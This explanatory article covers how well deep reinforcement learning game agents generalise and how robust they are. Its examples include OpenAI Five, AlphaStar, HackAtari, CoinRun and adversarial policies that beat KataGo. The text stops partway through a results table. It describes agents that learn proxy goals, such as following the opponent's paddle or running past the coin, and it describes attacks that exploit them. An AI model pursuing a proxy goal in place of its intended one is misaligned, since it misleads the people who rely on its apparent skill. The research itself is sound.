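Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent worked on larger hero pools in Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type, known as a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises OpenAI for stopping at 17 heroes and says that the 25-hero attempt led to "unacceptably slow training and degraded AI performance". That is harsher than OpenAI's own account, in which the new heroes were improving when time ran out. But the Tencent researchers had also seen learning break down when they trained on random combinations from a large pool of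 heroes, so they introduced the heroes in stages.

First they divided 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two fixed teams of five, using data from human games to choose evenly matched teams. A separate, smaller network learned each group by self-play. Then they distilled the four networks into a single larger one, training it to imitate both their choice of actions and their estimates of how the game was going. The large network played with random line-ups from all 40 heroes only after this distillation.

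The resulting agent won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against players in the game's highest rank. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion team pairings, more than 43,000 times as many as OpenAI Five faced, which is further evidence that the number of pairings is a poor measure of difficulty. The result supports OpenAI's belief that the problem was solvable, at least up to 40 heroes in a similar game. But the solution included a new training schedule, whereas OpenAI had concluded from Dota that the improvement it needed was scale. The agent also did not play the full game, which has 113 heroes according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

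The number of pairings does matter for drafting. OpenAI calculated the agent's chance of winning for every possible pairing of line-ups in advance. At a thousand pairings per second, that would take about 80 minutes for 17 heroes and about 700,000 years for 117. Irpan pointed out that a full hero pool would need a drafting method that learns. Tencent built one, using Monte Carlo tree search and a network that predicted the outcome of a draft.

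Some other restrictions seem to reflect problems with learning more than unfinished engineering. Berner and colleagues found that when they let the network control an action that a script had handled, the agent sometimes learned very quickly never to use it, because its early attempts were poor. It then missed the rare situations in which the action helps. When they trained their second agent from scratch, a single item called Divine Rapier could make its performance decline. The item is powerful, but it falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. They guessed that this made rewards too erratic for the network to predict. With the item banned, the agent kept improving. The first agent had no such trouble, perhaps because they had added the item late in its training. So when and how they added a part of the game could matter a great deal, and enough compute alone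 would not necessarily have let an agent learn the rest of Dota.

### Three days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five over the internet in an event called the Arena. OpenAI said beforehand that it wanted to learn how exploitable the agent was, since it knew that people could exploit the one-against-one bot. The hero pool was still limited. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the bots did not learn during the event, so a team that found a winning method could use it again.

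OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes straight after the draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people usually left when they were losing, although a few probably had technical problems or something else to do. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of about 99.0%.

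The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* credits it to Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, which won in 45 minutes. Most of the players who beat the agent were very good. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the average rating of the 115 people on winning teams as 6,500, while OpenAI had put the 99th percentile at 5,500.

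One team beat the bots ten times, accounting for nearly a quarter of the bots' losses (Engadget, *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days*, 2019). ONE Esports describes ten wins in a row and explains the team's tactics. The players avoided group fights and attacked along separate lanes, a tactic called split-pushing. They killed the bots' creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Dota makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots could not break in. The players also used invisibility, which the bots handled poorly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before slipping away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the building that decides the game, they destroyed it before the bots came back to defend it.

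The method fits what people had already seen. The Wire had noticed in 2018 that the bots tended not to split up, and Berner and colleagues say that even the later versions "relied heavily on large group battles". In self-play, such an agent gets much more practice against opponents who fight in groups than against opponents who refuse to. That is probably why the method worked, though nobody tested it. The scripts may also have contributed, since Dota players normally buy special items to reveal invisible enemies and a script bought the bots' items. Brockman said that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but that the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

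Brockman saw the Arena as good news overall. He told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats bots programmed by hand. A comparison with 2017 supports his view. Over about 1,000 games that year, visitors to one event found several ways to beat the one-against-one bot, while fewer than 1% of the teams in the Arena won a game.

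The ten-game streak still shows that the 99% win rate is an average over opponents, not a fair estimate of the agent's chances against every team. If the successful team had had only the average chance of about 1% in each game, ten wins in a row would have been all but impossible. A team needs to win about 93% of its games to have even a 50% chance of such a streak. The agent was therefore extremely strong on average, but it was probably the underdog against at least one fixed strategy when good players used it. The Arena lasted just over three days, and most entrants were not professionals. More time, or an opponent trained specifically to find weaknesses, might have revealed strategies that beat the agent even more reliably.

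### StarCraft II and Generals.io

AlphaStar also played under special conditions when it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. Every game used the same map and only Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races, though TLO normally plays a different one. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, without moving a camera.

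In January 2019 MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera instead of seeing the whole map, and he won. He kept flying a transport with a few strong units into AlphaStar's base, then pulling them out when AlphaStar brought its army home to deal with them. AlphaStar could have built an aircraft to intercept the transport but did not, and MaNa used the time to assemble an army that beat it. This repeated mistake is better evidence of AlphaStar's weaknesses than the camera is. The loss doesn't show that the earlier wins depended on seeing the whole map, because DeepMind reported that the camera version was almost as strong in internal tests, and it had trained for only seven days.

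DeepMind removed most of these conditions for the version that reached Grandmaster later that year. It played all three races under rules that professional players had approved, with a camera and a cap on how fast it could act. It played on the public ladder, the system that matches and ranks players online, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. That is not the same as beating the world champion, and people on the ladder still won some games against it.

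A later agent topped a public ladder for Generals.io under the game's ordinary rules. In this browser game, two players spread their armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent from scratch for seven days on four graphics processors, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. During training, they placed the two bases close together at first and moved them apart as the agent improved. On the ladder, it played the standard one-against-one game at the usual pace of one move every half second.

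The agent came first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the ladder and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won about 70% of its games against the strongest group of human players, those rated 100 or above. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, one by 32 games to 18 and the other by 189 to 67. The community regards the second of these as the best player ever.

Generals.io is far simpler than Dota. The board is at most 23 by 23 squares, there are no heroes or items, and a player makes only one kind of move. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that OpenAI Five would have mastered all 117 heroes. It does show that a self-play agent can reach the top without its makers restricting the rules. The best human players also got to play many games against one unchanging version of the agent, which OG never did. N0tail expected 50 games to be enough for OG to win reliably.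 The best human Generals.io player played 256 and won about a quarter of them.

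## Do the learned skills survive a change in the game?

An agent's skill can carry over to a changed game in two ways. The agent may play well with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer, or it may play badly at first but relearn faster than a new agent would learn from nothing. Agents trained on one fixed game usually fail when the game changes, even when it gets easier. However, OpenAI Five relearned quickly after many changes to Dota.

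### Early tests on Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) at the AI company Vicarious built their own version, with variants that moved objects but kept the same physics. They trained A3C, a leading algorithm at the time, on the standard layout and tested it on the variants with no further training. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game, while Vicarious's own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. With an extra wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 9.6 and the Schema Network 35.2.

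According to Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), deep reinforcement learning "wins the game but misses the point". The Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball when it meets a paddle, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that lead there. Its rules hold wherever the paddle is. A3C learns directly which action to take for a given picture, and it has never seen a picture with a raised paddle.

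One weakness of the comparison is that the Schema Network received a ready-made list of objects, while A3C had to find them in the picture. That probably matters less than it seems, because adding the same information to A3C's input raised its score with the higher paddle only to 11.1 and did not help with the wall. A bigger problem is that A3C trained for 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount for Atari games, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard layout. Vicarious describes its play there as expert, but readers cannot tell how far its score fell. In the company's version of Space Invaders, which has scores for both conditions, raising the player's bunkers by 3% reduced A3C's average by about a fifth, from 44.2 to 34.5 out of a possible 50.

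In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran a more careful test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid, earns points for covering each line segment for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers trained an agent until it stopped improving, after about 50 million actions. Every training game began from the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. The researchers then changed one thing at a time in their own copy of the game.

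In one example, the agent started with a single segment already filled in. This put it slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. Performance fell most when up to four segments were filled in or the player started somewhere else. In those tests the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. The network's estimates of how many points the agent would earn from each position were roughly right in the normal game but consistently too high in the altered ones.

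Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered game to find out whether the changes had simply made the game harder. The new agents earned 90% of the original agent's normal reward with random starting places and 77% with segments filled in, so those versions were learnable. With some enemies removed, even an agent trained on that version reached only 14%, so the original agent's failure there is weaker evidence of brittleness.

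### HackAtari makes the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took this further with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games. Most of the variants are easier than the original or differ only in appearance. If an agent does badly at an easier game, the game's difficulty cannot explain the failure. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers made the variants by overwriting values in the console's memory during play.

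In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one variant stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts, one variant removes the monkeys and the coconuts. In Frostbite, the igloo game that Lake and colleagues discussed, one variant lines up the ice floes and keeps them still.

The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from the screen. Other people had already trained most of them. Each had trained only on the original game, for the usual 200 million frames. The agents did not learn during the tests.

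For comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded scores, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The researchers give the number of participants as 128 when describing the study's design and 134 when reporting its results, with at least eight per game.

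They measured the effect of each change as

[(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|,

where S is the player's score on the original game, S′ is the score on the variant, and R and R′ are what a program pressing random buttons scores on each. An agent that beats the random program by 100 points on the original and by 40 on the variant has a change of −60%. At −100%, its whole advantage over random play has gone.

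People improved greatly on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on two more. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for a robbery. They did clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze. The researchers suggest that participants may have been tired by then, or may have learned safe routes that didn't exist in the new maze.

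The agents usually got worse. IMPALA, the least affected of the six, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other five lost more. The table gives some of the scores for IMPALA and for PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. Each score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
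| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All bricks are red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

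In Breakout, PPO played just as well when all the bricks turned red, but it could hardly score when the paddle and ball turned red. It had presumably learned to find the ball and paddle by their brightness or colour, and did not need to tell one row of bricks from another.

### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The game's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's height. An earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents decide where to move by looking at the opponent's paddle.

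Nobody would notice this from watching ordinary games, because the agent is in the right place at the right time. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that influence a network's choice, are also inconclusive. They highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

The HackAtari variant separates the two explanations by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball behaves as before and the opponent is no harder to beat, so an agent that follows the ball should play as well as ever. But five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, four of them from near-perfect scores. The sixth, IMPALA, scored almost the same as before, so it seems to have relied much less on the opponent.

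### How fair is the comparison with people?

Unlike the agents, the people in the study could learn while they played the variant. Blüml and colleagues also excluded each person's worst quarter of games from the score, which probably removed many of the first clumsy attempts. After half an hour of practice, most participants would still have been improving at the original game as well. The study therefore measures how well people do with a few minutes to adjust, which is a slightly easier test than zero-shot transfer.

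The researchers also chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them and people were likely to do well, so the figure of 10 out of 15 does not estimate the share of all possible changes that would defeat IMPALA. They tested the agents on another 17 variants without a human comparison, and IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half on only six of those.

None of this explains why PPO scored 13,525 in Kangaroo with monkeys and coconuts but zero when they were removed. A person who needed a minute to adjust would still score points in some typical games.

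IMPALA still averaged above human level across the variants. Human level here means the score of professional game testers on the original games, not that of the online participants. An agent that starts far above this level can lose much of its score and still exceed it. Easier variants can also raise the agent's score while the human level stays fixed. For example, when the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000. The average can therefore be high despite complete failure at Kangaroo, Frostbite and several other games.

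The researchers do not know why IMPALA held up better. They point to its more complex network and to features of its training, such as its correction for data from older policies, but they did not test these separately.

They tested Vicarious's proposed remedy, which was to give agents objects instead of pixels. Changes of colour had little effect on these agents. In Boxing, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer turned red, while the score of a version that saw only masks marking the objects fell from 94 to 80. Most changes to the way a game worked still caused large losses. The best object-based agents, called SCoBots, choose their actions with decision trees. They lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games, which was much better than the other agents but still well short of the human players.

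### Why would an agent learn what never changes?

Defenders of these agents reasonably reply that training rewards an agent for its score in the game it is playing, so it doesn't reward the agent for learning to handle changes that never occur in that game.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle is at close to the same height as the ball nearly all the time during training. A policy that follows the paddle therefore chooses almost the same actions, and earns almost the same reward, as one that follows the ball. Since training compares policies only by reward, it cannot favour the one people would consider correct. The result depends on which signal the network happens to learn first.

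Kangaroo is similar. Players earn points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey, and Blüml and colleagues note that the agents concentrate on fighting. Without monkeys, the agent loses its main source of points. It had learned to score well in the original game, but not that the mother should reach her joey, which a person would understand from a glance at the screen.

This explains the failures, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If very different policies can earn the same score in a fixed game, then a high score is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. The human participants had also seen only the original game, but they coped with the changes because they brought outside knowledge, the kind that Dubey and colleagues had made useless by changing the graphics.

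The reply can be tested, though, because it implies that agents trained on varied games should handle variation better. Witty and colleagues found early support for this in Amidar. They trained one agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every game, so that it learned from many different positions. In the altered games, it earned almost twice as much reward as the ordinary agent. More training on the fixed game made the agent slightly worse at coping with changes.

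### Training on thousands of levels

The best-known tests of the prediction use games whose levels a program generates at random, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Truong and colleagues later included the game in their comparison with people.

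Nine agents each trained with PPO for 256 million steps. Eight of them practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply. The gap between an agent's success on its training levels and on new ones shows how much of its skill is specific to the levels it practised on. This gap was substantial for agents with fewer than about 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply, which saw about two million levels, did best on new levels.

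Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to a set of 16 games called Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap. Larger networks did better on new levels and also learned from less play.

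These results support the defenders. The same algorithm generalises much better when its training varies more, so the failure to generalise is not inherent to reinforcement learning. Larger networks also generalised better, which fits the view that scale helps, but in the Amidar study some smaller networks coped slightly better with changes. A larger network may help when training is varied and hurt when there is only one game to memorise, although no single experiment has compared the two situations directly.

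But thousands of levels is a lot of variety for a simple running and jumping game. The new levels also come from the same generator as the old ones and have the same kinds of obstacles in new arrangements. An agent can learn to handle any level the generator produces and still fail when a feature that was the same in every level changes.

The clearest example comes from CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), di Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere and found that a trained agent would often run past it to the end. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin. Agents made this mistake less often when the coin was placed at random in a small share of the training levels. This is the same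 problem as in Pong, even though CoinRun has a practically unlimited number of levels. Varied training levels prepare an agent for changes in the features that varied, so the people who design the training have to anticipate what might change.

### OpenAI Five beside human teammates

OpenAI knew that its Dota agent would need varied training games. Besides mixing the line-ups, Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes' starting gold, speed and strength, and randomly changed the items the heroes bought. They also set the health of the monster Roshan anywhere between zero and its normal value. Without this, early versions of the agent would have lost every fight with Roshan and learned to avoid it permanently.

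At the match against OG, OpenAI revealed that the agent could also play on a team with people. In training, copies of the same network had controlled every hero, so the agent had never had a teammate that played differently. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match at The International in 2018 but had assumed that this would require special training, and it was surprised by how well the agent played with people.

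The switch was technically easy. Each copy controls only its own hero, so if a person takes over one hero, the other four copies can carry on as before. But nobody could know in advance whether these copies would still play sensibly next to someone who moved, fought and retreated at unexpected moments.

The evidence that the bots cooperated with people comes from the testers' impressions. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported and had learned from the bots, and the commentator Sheever recalled that one bot's hero had died for her. OpenAI gave no win rates for mixed teams. But four very strong players can make a fifth feel well supported without adjusting to that person, and a hero may die near a teammate because the bot misjudged a fight. The result shows that the agent's play did not become much worse with unfamiliar teammates, whereas PPO's did in Kangaroo without the monkeys. To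 show that the agent cooperated with people, OpenAI would have had to compare mixed teams with, for example, teams in which the bots could not see what the human player was doing.

### Relearning after a change

An agent that fails at first may still have learned something useful for the new game, but the early studies provide little evidence of this. Kansky and colleagues trained a Progressive Network on standard Breakout, then continued training it on the version with the extra wall. A Progressive Network keeps its old network unchanged and adds a new one that can use what the old one learned. It still needed a lot of practice with the wall, but they did not train a new agent from scratch for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the earlier training helped.

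Witty and colleagues kept the parts of their Amidar networks that process the picture and retrained the rest for 25 million steps on a version of the game in which the enemies moved by different rules. The agents trained from varied starting positions were the best at coping with changes immediately, but they were not consistently better after retraining, so the two abilities seem to be partly separate.

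OpenAI Five was the largest test of relearning. During its ten months of training, Valve released new versions of Dota, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and information for the network to use. Researchers normally restart training from random parameters after such changes, because a network built for one set of inputs does not fit another. Restarting every two weeks was impractical, so OpenAI developed methods, which it called "surgery", for altering the network and continuing its training.

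The aim was to produce a new network that played exactly as well as the old one and could then learn more. Suppose that one unit in the network calculates

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂

from two observations. To add a third observation, such as the time until Roshan reappears, surgery gives it a weight of zero:

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0·x₃

The result is the same as before, so the agent's play does not change. Training can then change the zero to another value if the new information is useful.

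A similar method makes a layer wider. If the layer calculates y = W₁x + b₁ and the next one calculates z = W₂y + b₂, surgery adds new rows of random numbers to W₁ and b₁ and new columns of zeros to W₂. The new units produce random values, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so z stays the same. The new rows must be random because identical units would all receive the same updates and never learn different things.

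Berner and colleagues could not always preserve the agent's behavior exactly. In August 2018, they doubled the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, which raised the parameter count from about 44 million to 157 million. The method of using zeros fails here because the memory units feed back into one another, so the team gave the new connections random values small enough not to reduce the agent's skill noticeably.

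Changes to the game itself required a different approach. One change involved "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back at once. A script had controlled buyback, and when OpenAI gave that control to the network all at once, the network used it badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its skill dropped significantly. OpenAI solved this by introducing new features in a few training games at first and gradually increasing the share to 100%. If the agent got worse, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

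New versions of Dota were often easier to handle. Berner and colleagues found they could simply switch training to the new version, because the old policy played well enough in it to adapt smoothly. OpenAI moved to version 7.21d only eight days before the match against OG, and the agent still won. A new agent would have needed about two months of training to reach that level, which is good evidence that OpenAI Five relearned much faster than an agent starting from nothing.

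Berner and colleagues count more than twenty successful surgeries, although their list of major changes has 15 dates, some with several changes each. They estimate that restarting training twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of ten, but admit that they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart.

### Rerun and the cost of a long history

After the OG match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun took about a fifth as much compute to train as the final OpenAI Five and beat it in over 98% of games. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

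Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to confirm that surgery saved time, and it did. But they also concluded that OpenAI Five had levelled off below what an agent trained from scratch could reach. Some bad habits or limitations had apparently carried over from each version to the next along with the skills.

The team came across a small example by accident. Early in the project, they had given the network an extra input for an experiment they soon abandoned. Surgery could not easily remove parts of a network, so 128 leftover parameters stayed in place, and months of training adjusted them along with everything else. While looking for an unrelated error, a team member set them all to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Training had not produced this improvement, and the team never fully understood why zero worked so well.

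Rerun does not prove that surgery caused the lower level, because OpenAI Five's long run also included many experiments with training settings, some of which went badly. In the days before The International in 2018, for example, the team frantically changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Rerun followed a much simpler schedule based on what they had learned. To isolate the effect of surgery, the team would have needed to train two agents with equally good settings, one with surgery and one without.

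After any single change, continuing to train the old network was far quicker than starting again. Over the course of twenty changes, however, training a new network from scratch on the final design produced a better agent with a fifth of the compute, though OpenAI could only know that design because it had kept training the old agent.

The changes were also modest compared with a move to another game. Most of the map, heroes and rules stayed the same between versions, and many surgeries only added information that the network could at first ignore. In those cases the agent kept its skill because engineers built the new network to compute the same outputs as the old one, not because it had generalised. OpenAI described this kind of continued training as an open challenge in other domains. The success with Dota is not evidence that the same network would have had a head start in StarCraft.

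## How does a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

An agent can also fail when the game is the same as in training and only the opponent is unfamiliar. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that plays Go about as well as a beginner. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at a setting where KataGo is far better than any person.

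### The rules of Go, and KataGo

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then takes all its stones off the board. Go players call a group dead when its owner can no longer save it, though it often stays on the board.

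A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second. People agree on which groups are dead and remove them before counting. Programs that play each other need rules a computer can apply without that agreement, and the two ways of counting can produce different winners.

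David Wu created KataGo and published its code. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random play and learns from self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo played 4.2 million games in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. This training made it stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, and used about a fiftieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for about 30 times as many processor-days as Wu's original.

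KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Its tree search explores the proposed moves and uses these estimates to judge the positions it reaches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman from about 128 visits per move.

### Exploitability and self-play

A win rate against ordinary opponents measures average-case performance. Exploitability measures the worst case. Let u(π′, π) be the average payoff of an opponent π′ against the policy π, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let v be the payoff when both sides play perfectly. Then

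exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v,

where the maximum runs over every possible opponent π′.

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

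Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any actual opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, v averages 0, so when an opponent wins a share w of its games, the exploitability is at least w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

Self-play always gives an agent an opponent that profits from its mistakes, but whether this makes the agent less exploitable depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose that each new copy of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only to beat the copy before it. If the first plays rock, the next plays paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. Every copy beats its predecessor, but the tenth is just as exploitable as the first. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes training methods for games of this kind, reports that earlier methods usually cycled or failed to settle.

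An idealised form of self-play avoids the cycle. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the overall mix of the opponent's past moves. If rock has been too common, paper is the best reply until it too becomes common, and then scissors is. These swings change the overall shares less as the history grows, and each share approaches a third. Mathematicians have proved that this procedure converges on unexploitable play in two-player zero-sum games.

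The proof assumes that at every step the player finds the best reply out of all possible strategies. A Go program only adjusts its network slightly after each batch of games, using positions that its own copies reached. KataGo's training adds random noise to the choice of moves so that the program sometimes tries unexpected ones. This can turn up a surprising single move, but it is very unlikely to produce a plan that takes a hundred moves to work. If none of the copies follows such a plan, the network never gets the data it needs to learn how to counter it.

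There was still a serious argument that this wouldn't matter for the best programs. In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, where a game is transitive if players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked player beats the lower. On this view, loops like rock-paper-scissors trouble weak players but not those near the top.

### An opponent that falls over

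The idea of training an opponent to exploit one particular agent's mistakes came from work on simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up, and instead lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner's own movements go wrong. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker but did worse against a normal one. An opponent that did nothing won less than 1% of the time, so the adversarial blocker had to learn the particular positions that disrupted this runner.

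These robots were far from superhuman, so a much stronger agent might not have the same weakness. Four of the six researchers joined the team that tested this possibility on KataGo.

### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo's moves rather than imitate them. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use its parameters.

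The adversary also needed a different kind of tree search. A self-play program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which is wrong when a beginner plays KataGo. So on KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary drew a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. On its own turns, it searched in the usual way. If KataGo was likely to blunder in some position, the adversary could find the blunder in advance and choose moves that led to that position.

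This is a perfect model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary would then need 4,096 times as much compute, so they used the model without search for most of the work.

An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started theirs against a weaker, older version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. They could do this because KataGo's old versions are public. In their later attack, they then increased KataGo's search in steps, from one visit per move to 131,072.

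The researchers tracked how much computation they used and checked whether ordinary people could beat the adversary, because its wins would show little if it were simply a better Go player.

### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computation used to train the version of KataGo it attacked. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

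The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human player would consider the scattered stones dead and KataGo the clear winner. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules used for these games, enemy stones are removed before scoring only where the surrounding groups are provably safe. KataGo therefore gets no points for a large area that still contains the adversary's stones, while the adversary gets full points for its corner.

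KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted an average lead of about 135 points, but KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

A small amount of search made the attack much less effective. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the usual form of the adversary. A program that placed stones at random around the outer edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but it too had little success once KataGo used four visits.

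In the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a commenter objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, and that the attack exploits technicalities of computer Go. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it first appeared.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was set to follow. Its network receives the rules as an input, and they chose the rules most common in its training. They had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass the way people do. This answers the objection that they tested KataGo at the wrong game. But a person who expected the dead stones to be removed would also have passed, so the losses are weak evidence of how well KataGo understands capture and territory.

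The researchers' better answer was to stop KataGo from passing while a pass could still lose it the game. The adversary then lost every game. They trained another adversary against this version of KataGo, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary first builds a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead. KataGo's stones surround it and join up in a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, it fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring, which changes the score so much that KataGo cannot recover.

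An expert on the team analysed one typical game, with KataGo as Black at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. The expert judged that any person at KataGo's usual level would have found the saving move trivial, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it too.

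In most games that KataGo lost, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

After training, the researchers tested the adversary on the ordinary KataGo, with passing allowed again:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
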